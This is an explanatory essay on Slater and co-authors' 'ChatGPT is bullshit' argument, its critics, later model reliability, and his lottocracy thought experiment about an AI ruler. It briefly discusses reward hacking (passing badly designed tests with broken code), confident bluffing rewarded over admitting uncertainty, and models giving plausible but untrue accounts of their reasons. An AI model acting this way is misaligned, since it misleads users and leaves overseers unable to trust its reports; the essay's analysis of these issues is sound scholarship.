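They then suggest that ChatGPT itself may have something like intentions. Its developers shaped it by a process similar to artificial selection, keeping what produced human-like text. Some philosophers of mind think this kind of selection can give a thing a purpose, like the heart's purpose of pumping blood, and they connect such purposes with the intentions of people and animals. If ChatGPT's purpose is to seem like an ordinary conversational partner, and if this counts as an intention, it intends to mislead people about what it is.

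The authors also use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. People do this when they say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. The authors argue that assuming ChatGPT wants to tell the truth leads to bad predictions about it, and that assuming it wants to pass for a person makes it easier to spot when it is likely to go wrong.

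The authors admit that both routes rely on disputed views about the mind. In *For Media Students and Professionals*, a recording made after the paper came out, Hicks says that they argue only "guardedly" for the hard version. Writing like a person is also different from trying to pass for one. Most people who open ChatGPT know that they are using a program, so it can fulfil its function without deceiving them about what it is. The hard version is more convincing for the student's essay, which is meant to fool somebody.

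The American biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu had already applied the label "bullshit" to ChatGPT in April 2023, in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*. They too rejected "hallucination" because it implies perception, and objected that both it and "confabulation" suggest a malfunction. If ChatGPT says that Mars has 2.5 billion inhabitants, it is working as designed. They accepted that bullshit requires an intention, but located it differently, arguing that it could belong to the people who designed the program to impress its users without taking enough care over the truth.

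Hicks, Humphries and Slater were not the first to call ChatGPT's output bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Their main addition was the idea of soft bullshit, which lets them use the label without deciding whose intention, if anyone's, is behind a false sentence.

### Why the wording matters

Even a reader who accepts all this might think that "hallucination" is a harmless figure of speech. In Scientific American, the authors give three reasons for caring about the choice of words:

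1. Misleading words make people more likely to misunderstand how the technology works, which they consider bad in itself.
2. Words affect how people relate to the technology. Psychological terms encourage them to see a chatbot as human. In an extreme case, someone working at Google became convinced that a chatbot there was sentient. The authors also mention drivers who have trusted "self-driving" cars too much.
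3. If people treat the program as an agent, they may blame it for errors that are the responsibility of its users or programmers. This matters more as hospitals and other important services adopt the technology.

The third reason fits the soft version of their argument better than the hard one, because saying that ChatGPT intends to deceive makes it sound as if it could share the blame. Calling it a machine that produces bullshit leaves the responsibility with people.

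The paper adds a practical reason. Engineers who think a model is misperceiving the world may try to correct its perception by connecting it to better sources, and the authors expected this to fail. In his recording, Hicks also warns journalists that a technology company may choose a metaphor for its own product because it is good for marketing.

When he speaks for himself, Slater concentrates on the user's responsibility. In *Truth, Verification and LLMs*, a short recording for people doing research or writing essays, he says that a language model is "not a source for truth" because it doesn't check anything against the real world, and that someone who relies on it heavily is failing in a duty to verify what they say. His description no longer fits every chatbot, because some can now look things up, but a person who puts their name to an essay still has to know whether it is true. In *Unintended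 Plagiarism via LLMs*, he warns that ChatGPT's ideas may be stolen from the people who wrote the web pages in its training data, so even a student who is only trying to cheat could get into more trouble than they expected.

### Readership and reception

The paper came out in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in early June 2024 and had over 400,000 reads by 2 July, according to Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* (2024). Universities were marking essays then, and many lecturers were complaining about students' use of AI. Hicks told the magazine that far more first- and second-year students were getting Cs and Ds, probably because of AI, and hoped the word "bullshit" might put some of them off using it. Humphries linked students' faith in ChatGPT to a wider belief that "tech bros" would solve society's problems. The article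 does not quote Slater.

Some early readers thought the idea was already familiar. A June 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, suggested that programs like ChatGPT produce "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". One commenter asked whether this was meant to be a new insight, since people had been describing ChatGPT in Frankfurt's terms since its release.

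## What has he written about AI since, and how has he answered critics?

Slater has kept writing about AI since "ChatGPT is bullshit" appeared in June 2024. He and his co-authors have defended their choice of word, including in a 2025 web article called "Bullshit", listed on the University of Glasgow's *Philosophy Research* page. He has also asked, in his own work, what could be wrong with AI even when it gets things right.

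### A second objection to "hallucination"

In 2025 Slater and Humphries published *Another reason to call bullshit on AI "hallucinations"*, a two-page article in the journal *AI & Society*. The objection in the 2024 paper was that ChatGPT cannot misperceive the world because it doesn't perceive anything. The new objection is that hallucinating is not an act of communication. A woman who sees a spider on a bare wall has hallucinated whether or not she tells anyone, and telling someone is a separate act. A chatbot's output is text for a reader, so it is more like telling someone about the spider than seeing it.

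Slater and Humphries therefore call the term a category error "even as a metaphor", according to their abstract on PhilPeople. A category error applies a description to the wrong kind of thing, such as a weight to the number seven. They prefer "bullshitting" because people bullshit by communicating.

This objection would still apply if chatbots could perceive, as some people might think they do now that they can process images. But many metaphors cross categories harmlessly, and nobody is confused to hear that a laptop has gone to sleep. To show that "hallucination" is worse than that, Slater and Humphries need evidence that it misleads people, so their case again depends on the concerns of the 2024 paper. Their objection also doesn't count against the rival term "confabulation", since people usually confabulate by telling somebody a story.

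### The reply to Licon

"LLMs bullshit by design", by Humphries, Hicks and Slater, was published in *Philosophy and Technology* in 2026. It is a reply to a 2025 article by Licon, who had offered a "complementary explanation" of how bullshit spreads. Licon suggested that language models produce bullshit because their training data contains so much of it. Humphries, Hicks and Slater reply that this is mistaken, and that ChatGPT produces bullshit because of the way it generates text.

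The two views explain one of Slater's own examples differently. Google's AI summaries once told users that geologists at Berkeley recommended eating at least one small rock a day, a claim that came from *The Onion*, a satirical news website. Licon's explanation seems to fit, because the nonsense was there before the model repeated it, but the source explains only why the claim was false. On the 2024 definition, a sentence repeated from a sound geology textbook would also have been bullshit, because the model would have produced it in the same way.

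The same reasoning applies to true answers. *On Chat AI and BS*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, points out that most of what chatbots produce is true, and not by accident, because most human writing contains truth about the world. Slater and his co-authors can accept this. Good training data makes a model's statements more accurate, but on their account it doesn't make the model care about accuracy.

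The two explanations have different practical consequences. If Licon is right, developers could reduce bullshit by removing it from the training data. The reply implies that a model trained on cleaner data would bullshit as much as before but say fewer false things. Many users would be satisfied with that, and Licon could say that his explanation covers the harmful part of the problem. Since he called his explanation complementary, he may not need to deny that the process matters too.

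### Other criticisms of the 2024 paper

The most detailed criticism comes from Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. They reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" because all three describe a program in terms of the human mind. They rely on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that metaphors work by mapping something familiar onto something less familiar. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can say which parts correspond, or because the supposedly familiar thing is unclear.

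Pantsar and Fabry think "hallucination" fails in all three ways. One of their reasons is that hallucinations occur in perception, whereas producing language is a kind of action. Slater and Humphries gave a similar reason a year later but, unlike them, Pantsar and Fabry don't think "bullshit" is any better.

Pantsar and Fabry object that the idea of soft bullshit, the kind that involves no intention to mislead, still treats ChatGPT as a person. Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe the program as "engaged in the business" of producing statements, and their definition mentions the speaker's agenda. Pantsar and Fabry reply that ChatGPT isn't engaged in anything and has no agenda. The point about the agenda is not very damaging, because soft bullshit only requires that the speaker is not trying to hide an agenda, which is true of a program that has none.

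Pantsar and Fabry make a stronger case against calling ChatGPT's output hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead. The 2024 paper argued that people can usefully treat ChatGPT as if it had intentions. The two object that this shifts the question from whether ChatGPT has intentions to whether people ascribe them to it. A person's words don't become deceptive because a listener finds it helpful to think of them that way. Pantsar and Fabry also call the claim that OpenAI's developers built ChatGPT to deceive people about its purpose "speculative at best".

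Pantsar and Fabry would rather call a chatbot's mistakes "inaccurate" or "wrong". These words are clear and suit the factual mistakes Pantsar and Fabry want to describe, but Slater and his co-authors want to describe everything a chatbot produces, including its correct answers. Describing how chatbots produce text, rather than their failures, requires a different word, though it doesn't have to be "bullshit".

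Another objection is that a program that cannot care about truth cannot be indifferent to it either. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature website for researchers, argues that Frankfurt's theory is about what speakers *should* care about. A politician who ignores the facts violates a standard that applies to him, but a language model without beliefs or goals is "not a norm-bound speaker", so it has no such standard to violate. The post warns that blaming ChatGPT distracts from whether its designers have set the right constraints.

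Sarah Fisher draws a distinction in "Large language models and their big bullshit potential" (2024) that offers a partial answer. She separates the act of bullshitting from bullshit itself, and leaves open whether bullshit always comes from bullshitting. If it doesn't, a text could be bullshit although nobody was bullshitting, and the responsibility would lie with whoever published it or built the program. But Slater and his co-authors say that language models are bullshitting, so to use this answer they would have to give up part of their claim.

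David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan argue that an account of bullshit in language models should focus on output rather than process, according to Jeremy Wyatt's *Output first* (2026), an abstract for a talk on the debate. Wyatt finds this compelling but notes that they don't work out such an account in detail, so he proposes one based entirely on the quality of the models' output.

An output-based account is attractive because it judges identical texts alike. Suppose a careful doctor and a chatbot write the same accurate paragraph about a drug. On the 2024 account, only the chatbot's paragraph is bullshit, which seems odd to a patient who just wants to know about the drug. The best reason to consider the process as well is that the patient will have more questions, and knowing how the answers are produced helps them decide whether to rely on the next one.

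Slater's publication list on PhilPeople includes no reply to any of these critics except Licon. That reply suggests how he would answer Gunkel and Coghlan, since he insists there that the process is what matters. It is harder to guess what he would say to Pantsar and Fabry about hard bullshit.

### Reliability and indifference in later systems

"ChatGPT is bullshit" made two claims that need different tests. Its authors doubted that connecting models to other programs, or training them to reason step by step, would completely fix their inaccuracy. They also claimed that the models are indifferent to truth.

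Later systems have been far more reliable than the paper led readers to expect. *New sources of inaccuracy* reports OpenAI's August 2025 statement that GPT-5 had made "significant advances" in reducing hallucinations. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

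The 2024 paper had used poor results on simple mathematics as evidence that other programs would not help much. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a very strong counterexample, but it doesn't show that ordinary chatbot answers are reliable. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model can make many mistakes and still finish with a correct proof. Someone who asks a chatbot about a dead relative or a local by-law has no such checker. The paper's literal claim, that these methods would not *completely* solve the problem, therefore still holds, but it is much weaker than the paper's examples suggested.

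The proof has less bearing on the charge of indifference, because a true statement can still be bullshit under the paper's definition. The way developers now train these models might refute that charge. In one common method, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

There is a good case that this gives a model something like concern for truth. If selection for human-like text can give ChatGPT a purpose, as the 2024 paper suggested, so can selection for correct answers. The paper's other test, asking what the program seems to want, supports this too. A model working on a proof can test a step, find an error and start again, where Frankfurt's bullshitter would happily leave the error in. The best way to predict what such a model will do is to assume it wants a valid proof.

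The opposing argument is that such training rewards a model for passing the check, even if its answer is wrong. If a programming test is badly designed, a model can earn the reward with code that passes but doesn't work. The scoring can also encourage bluffing. Wyatt points to OpenAI's 2025 statement that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a student should answer every question. A model scored the same way learns to answer confidently whether or not it has grounds to, which is very close to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit.

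Tracking truth only as a means to a reward isn't enough to make a model a bullshitter, because Frankfurt's liar also cares about truth only as a means, and Frankfurt doesn't count him as one. The stronger point against the model is that it may stop tracking truth where nobody can check its answers. This suggests that a single system might bullshit about some subjects and not others, as people do.

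Slater and his co-authors could rely on their simpler argument about programs with no intentions, but it is too broad. It would also apply to a car's satellite navigation system, which has no intentions but produces spoken sentences that sound like sincere claims, such as "You have arrived." Few people would call these sentences bullshit, presumably because engineers built the system to track where the car is. If that is the difference, design matters, and a model built partly to get things right is a less clear case of bullshit than the ChatGPT of 2024.

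### What could be wrong with accurate AI

In October 2025 Slater published *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, a guest post on the political philosophy blog Justice Everywhere. He still described chatbots as indifferent to truth, but he acknowledged that technology companies had made reducing false output a high priority. He argued that attention to invented claims can hide other harms. A chatbot's statements may be harmful whether or not they are true. If it faithfully repeats what most people or most experts already believe, it may also make opinion more uniform, leave fewer challenges to orthodox views, and entrench any mistakes in them.

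The last of these worries is partly about training data, the subject of Licon's article. Slater can consistently hold both positions, because a model's repeating falsehoods from its data is a separate problem from its indifference to whether the data is right.

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (2025), which he also wrote alone, Slater goes further and imagines AI that makes excellent decisions. He begins with lottocracy, a system in which lawmakers are chosen by lottery rather than elected. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed a version with single-issue legislatures for areas such as agriculture or tax. Each would have about 300 members, who would consult experts and serve for three years, with a third leaving each year.

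Guerrero's main aim is to prevent what he calls capture, in which wealthy interests gain control of politicians. Paying a rising politician can be a good investment because she may influence many issues for decades, whereas a member of a single-issue legislature has a small say over one subject for three years. Guerrero argues that lottocracy might therefore be more responsive than elections to what the public wants, and produce better government.

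Lachlan Umbers has replied that the rich could influence the experts instead, and that inexperienced legislators might be easier to lobby. Slater assumes for the sake of argument that Guerrero is right about the benefits. He imagines an AI called Landru, after a computer that rules a society in *Star Trek*. Landru collects the views of the whole population and proposes policies that people generally agree are far better than those of their politicians. The politicians begin to adopt its proposals unchanged. When one politician ignores its advice, with bad results, the public votes to let Landru decide everything.

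Slater's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that responsiveness and good government are all that should determine how a society makes its laws.
2. Landru would do better than elected politicians on both counts. It could notice a change in public opinion at any time, give everyone's views equal weight and act immediately.
3. It could also do better than a single-issue legislature, whose members need time to learn about their subject, and it would probably cost less.
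4. So if someone built Landru, society ought to let it make the laws.
5. But a society that did this would lose something important, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

Slater acknowledges that Guerrero doesn't accept the assumption in step 1. The argument addresses a simplified version of Guerrero's view, and Guerrero can still say that lottocracy has other attractions that rule by AI would lack, such as ordinary citizens making the laws.

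Slater says the society would lose authorisation. He compares the society to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture herself. If she had told the assistant to decide such things, she wouldn't be wronged, but she might still feel that something was missing from her own part in the decision.

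Slater explains this by appealing to autonomy, or self-government. He draws on his Glasgow colleague Ben Colburn, who holds that autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and are responsible for the shape their lives take. Slater extends the idea to groups, since people often speak of a nation's autonomy. A nation whose laws come from Landru hasn't made them itself, even if they are exactly the laws it would have wanted.

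The obvious objection is that the citizens in the story voted for Landru. Slater replies that autonomy is something people have over a long period, so a single vote is not enough. The public must have a regular say, and to be responsible for the results, it must know enough about the policies and the reasons behind them. He does not say exactly how often people must vote or how much detail they need.

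These gaps matter because elections may not meet the standard either. Slater counts voting for a representative as a form of authorisation, yet few voters know the reasons for most of the laws their representatives pass. Guerrero proposed lottocracy partly because of public ignorance. If voting for a party every few years is good enough, voting on Landru just as often might be too, as long as people could find out why it had made its decisions.

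Slater doesn't rule this out. He thinks a lottery-based legislature could respect autonomy if its members explained their proposals and the public then voted on them. Ireland did something similar when a citizens' assembly helped set the question for its referendum on abortion. An AI could also draft laws for the public to approve, but only if people could understand why it preferred them to the alternatives. Many machine-learning systems are "black boxes", whose inner workings are obscure even when their inputs and outputs are known. Slater therefore calls for explainable AI, meaning systems that show how they reach their conclusions. Not every citizen would have to follow the explanation, as long as some could explain it to the rest.

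This requirement is harder to meet than it looks if the AI is a language model. On Slater's account of ChatGPT, a model asked for its reasons would produce a plausible explanation whether or not it was the real one. Citizens who voted based on that explanation would wrongly believe they were informed.

Slater applies the same reasoning to algorithms that select job applicants, admit students or help to sentence criminals. Critics usually object that these systems are unfair, for example because some have disadvantaged women. Slater thinks organisations should have another worry, even when a system is fair. If a company rejects an applicant and nobody there knowingly authorised the decision, it is doubtful whether the company made it.
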